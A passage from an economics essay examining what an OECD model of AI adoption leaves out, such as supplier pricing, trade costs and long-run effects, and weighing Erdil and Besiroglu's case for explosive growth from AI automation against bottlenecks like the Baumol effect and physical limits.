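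A third assumption is that firms everywhere can buy foreign AI at a price that competition keeps low. The model leaves out AI companies and their profits. If AI saves an accounting firm €25 on a €100 job and the software costs €5, the firm's country gains €20 by adopting it. If a dominant American supplier can charge €20, the country gains only €5, so it loses less by not adopting. If a foreign government cut off access, the country would have no foreign AI to adopt. Competition looks strong at the moment. Research cited by the OECD team found that the quality-adjusted price of AI models fell by about 80% in two years.

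AI may also make trade cheaper, an effect the OECD study leaves out. A working paper for the World Trade Organization by Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues (2025) models AI as reducing the costs of both trade and production. Software that translates contracts, for instance, would make it easier for a French firm to hire a Polish accountant. A country without AI would get even cheaper imports, but more of its service firms would face foreign competitors.

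The last omission is probably the most serious for the argument about rivals. The OECD model leaves out new firms, new industries, emigration, and the build-up of experience and investment over time. These could turn a temporary delay into a lasting loss, as they did for Home's bookkeepers after the ban ended. The simulation by Misch and colleagues also omits them, and they expect larger gains in the long run if AI creates new industries or speeds up research. So these studies cannot show whether a country that lifts its restrictions after ten years would catch up.

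Neither study includes the possible benefits of slower adoption, such as better privacy or fewer accidents. Yıldırım asks whether such benefits outweigh the cost for Europe but does not answer the question.

### If AI could replace most workers

The OECD's formula limits how much AI can raise productivity because it treats AI as a tool that helps a person work faster. Even if AI could help with every task in the economy and use rose from nothing to 80% of firms, a 30% gain per task would raise productivity by 24% in ten years, or about 2.2% a year. Some economists think AI could replace the person instead, in which case this calculation would no longer apply.

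Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded Mechanize, reviewed the case for explosive growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They define explosive growth as growth about ten times as fast as today's. Their argument starts from the fact that a country can double its machines but can't double its workers in a few years. Extra machines with nobody to run them add less and less output. In a common textbook formula, doubling the machines alone raises output by about a quarter, while doubling both machines and workers doubles it.

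If AI can do nearly all human work, a country can add workers by building more computers. How fast output can grow then depends on how much of it the country reinvests. Suppose AI workers and machines produce as much each year as they cost to build. Each year, the country spends 40% of this output on building more of them, and 10% of the existing stock wears out. The stock and its output then both grow by 30% a year. Some of the new AI workers would also do research, which would make the others more productive and speed up growth further.

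At that speed even a short delay is costly. A country that grows at 2% while its rivals grow at 30% is 38% behind after two years. If it then adopts AI and grows as fast as they do, it stays 38% behind. If it instead went ten years without AI, it would be more than 90% behind.

Even this would not necessarily make the country poorer than before, because it could sell to very rich neighbours and buy their products cheaply. But those neighbours would also be buying energy and metals for their data centres and factories, which could push up prices. A country that exports copper might then become rich without using any AI, while one that imports gas might no longer be able to afford to heat its homes. The OECD model can't be used to test this because it leaves out the energy that AI uses.

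#### Bottlenecks

The main objection to explosive growth is that an economy's slowest essential tasks limit its output. If a job takes ten hours and AI learns to do nine of them instantly, someone still has to do the tenth, so output per worker can rise at most tenfold. The objection is weakened by the fact that this limits how far output can rise more than how quickly it rises. A tenfold rise over 30 years would still be 8% growth a year.

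Spending patterns create another bottleneck. If people spend 20% of their income on things AI can make, and the price of those things falls by 90%, the same purchases cost 18% less and everyone can afford about 22% more. A second 90% fall adds only about 2%, because these products are by then a tiny part of the household budget and most spending goes to things AI hasn't made cheaper. Economists call this the Baumol effect. The OECD team expects trade to soften it, since a country can import more of what it is slow to produce.

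Physical limits are harder to overcome. Power stations take years to build, and drug trials have to wait for the disease to progress. More intelligence may shorten some of these delays, but nobody knows how many. An OECD assessment in 2025 concluded that AI was still far from matching people across the range of human abilities. If so, the argument's premise was false, at least for the AI of that time, but newer models have made much of the evidence out of date.

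Erdil and Besiroglu also consider regulation one of the more serious things that could prevent explosive growth. If every large economy restricted AI, no rival would grow at 30%, and a country that joined them would lose little relative to its rivals. If one or two large economies didn't restrict it, the countries that did would fall behind at the speed described above. The economic cost of a restriction would therefore depend mostly on what other governments decided.

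Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. They were much less cautious in a later essay with Barnett, where they wrote that any nation that doesn't adopt AI is certain to fall far behind.
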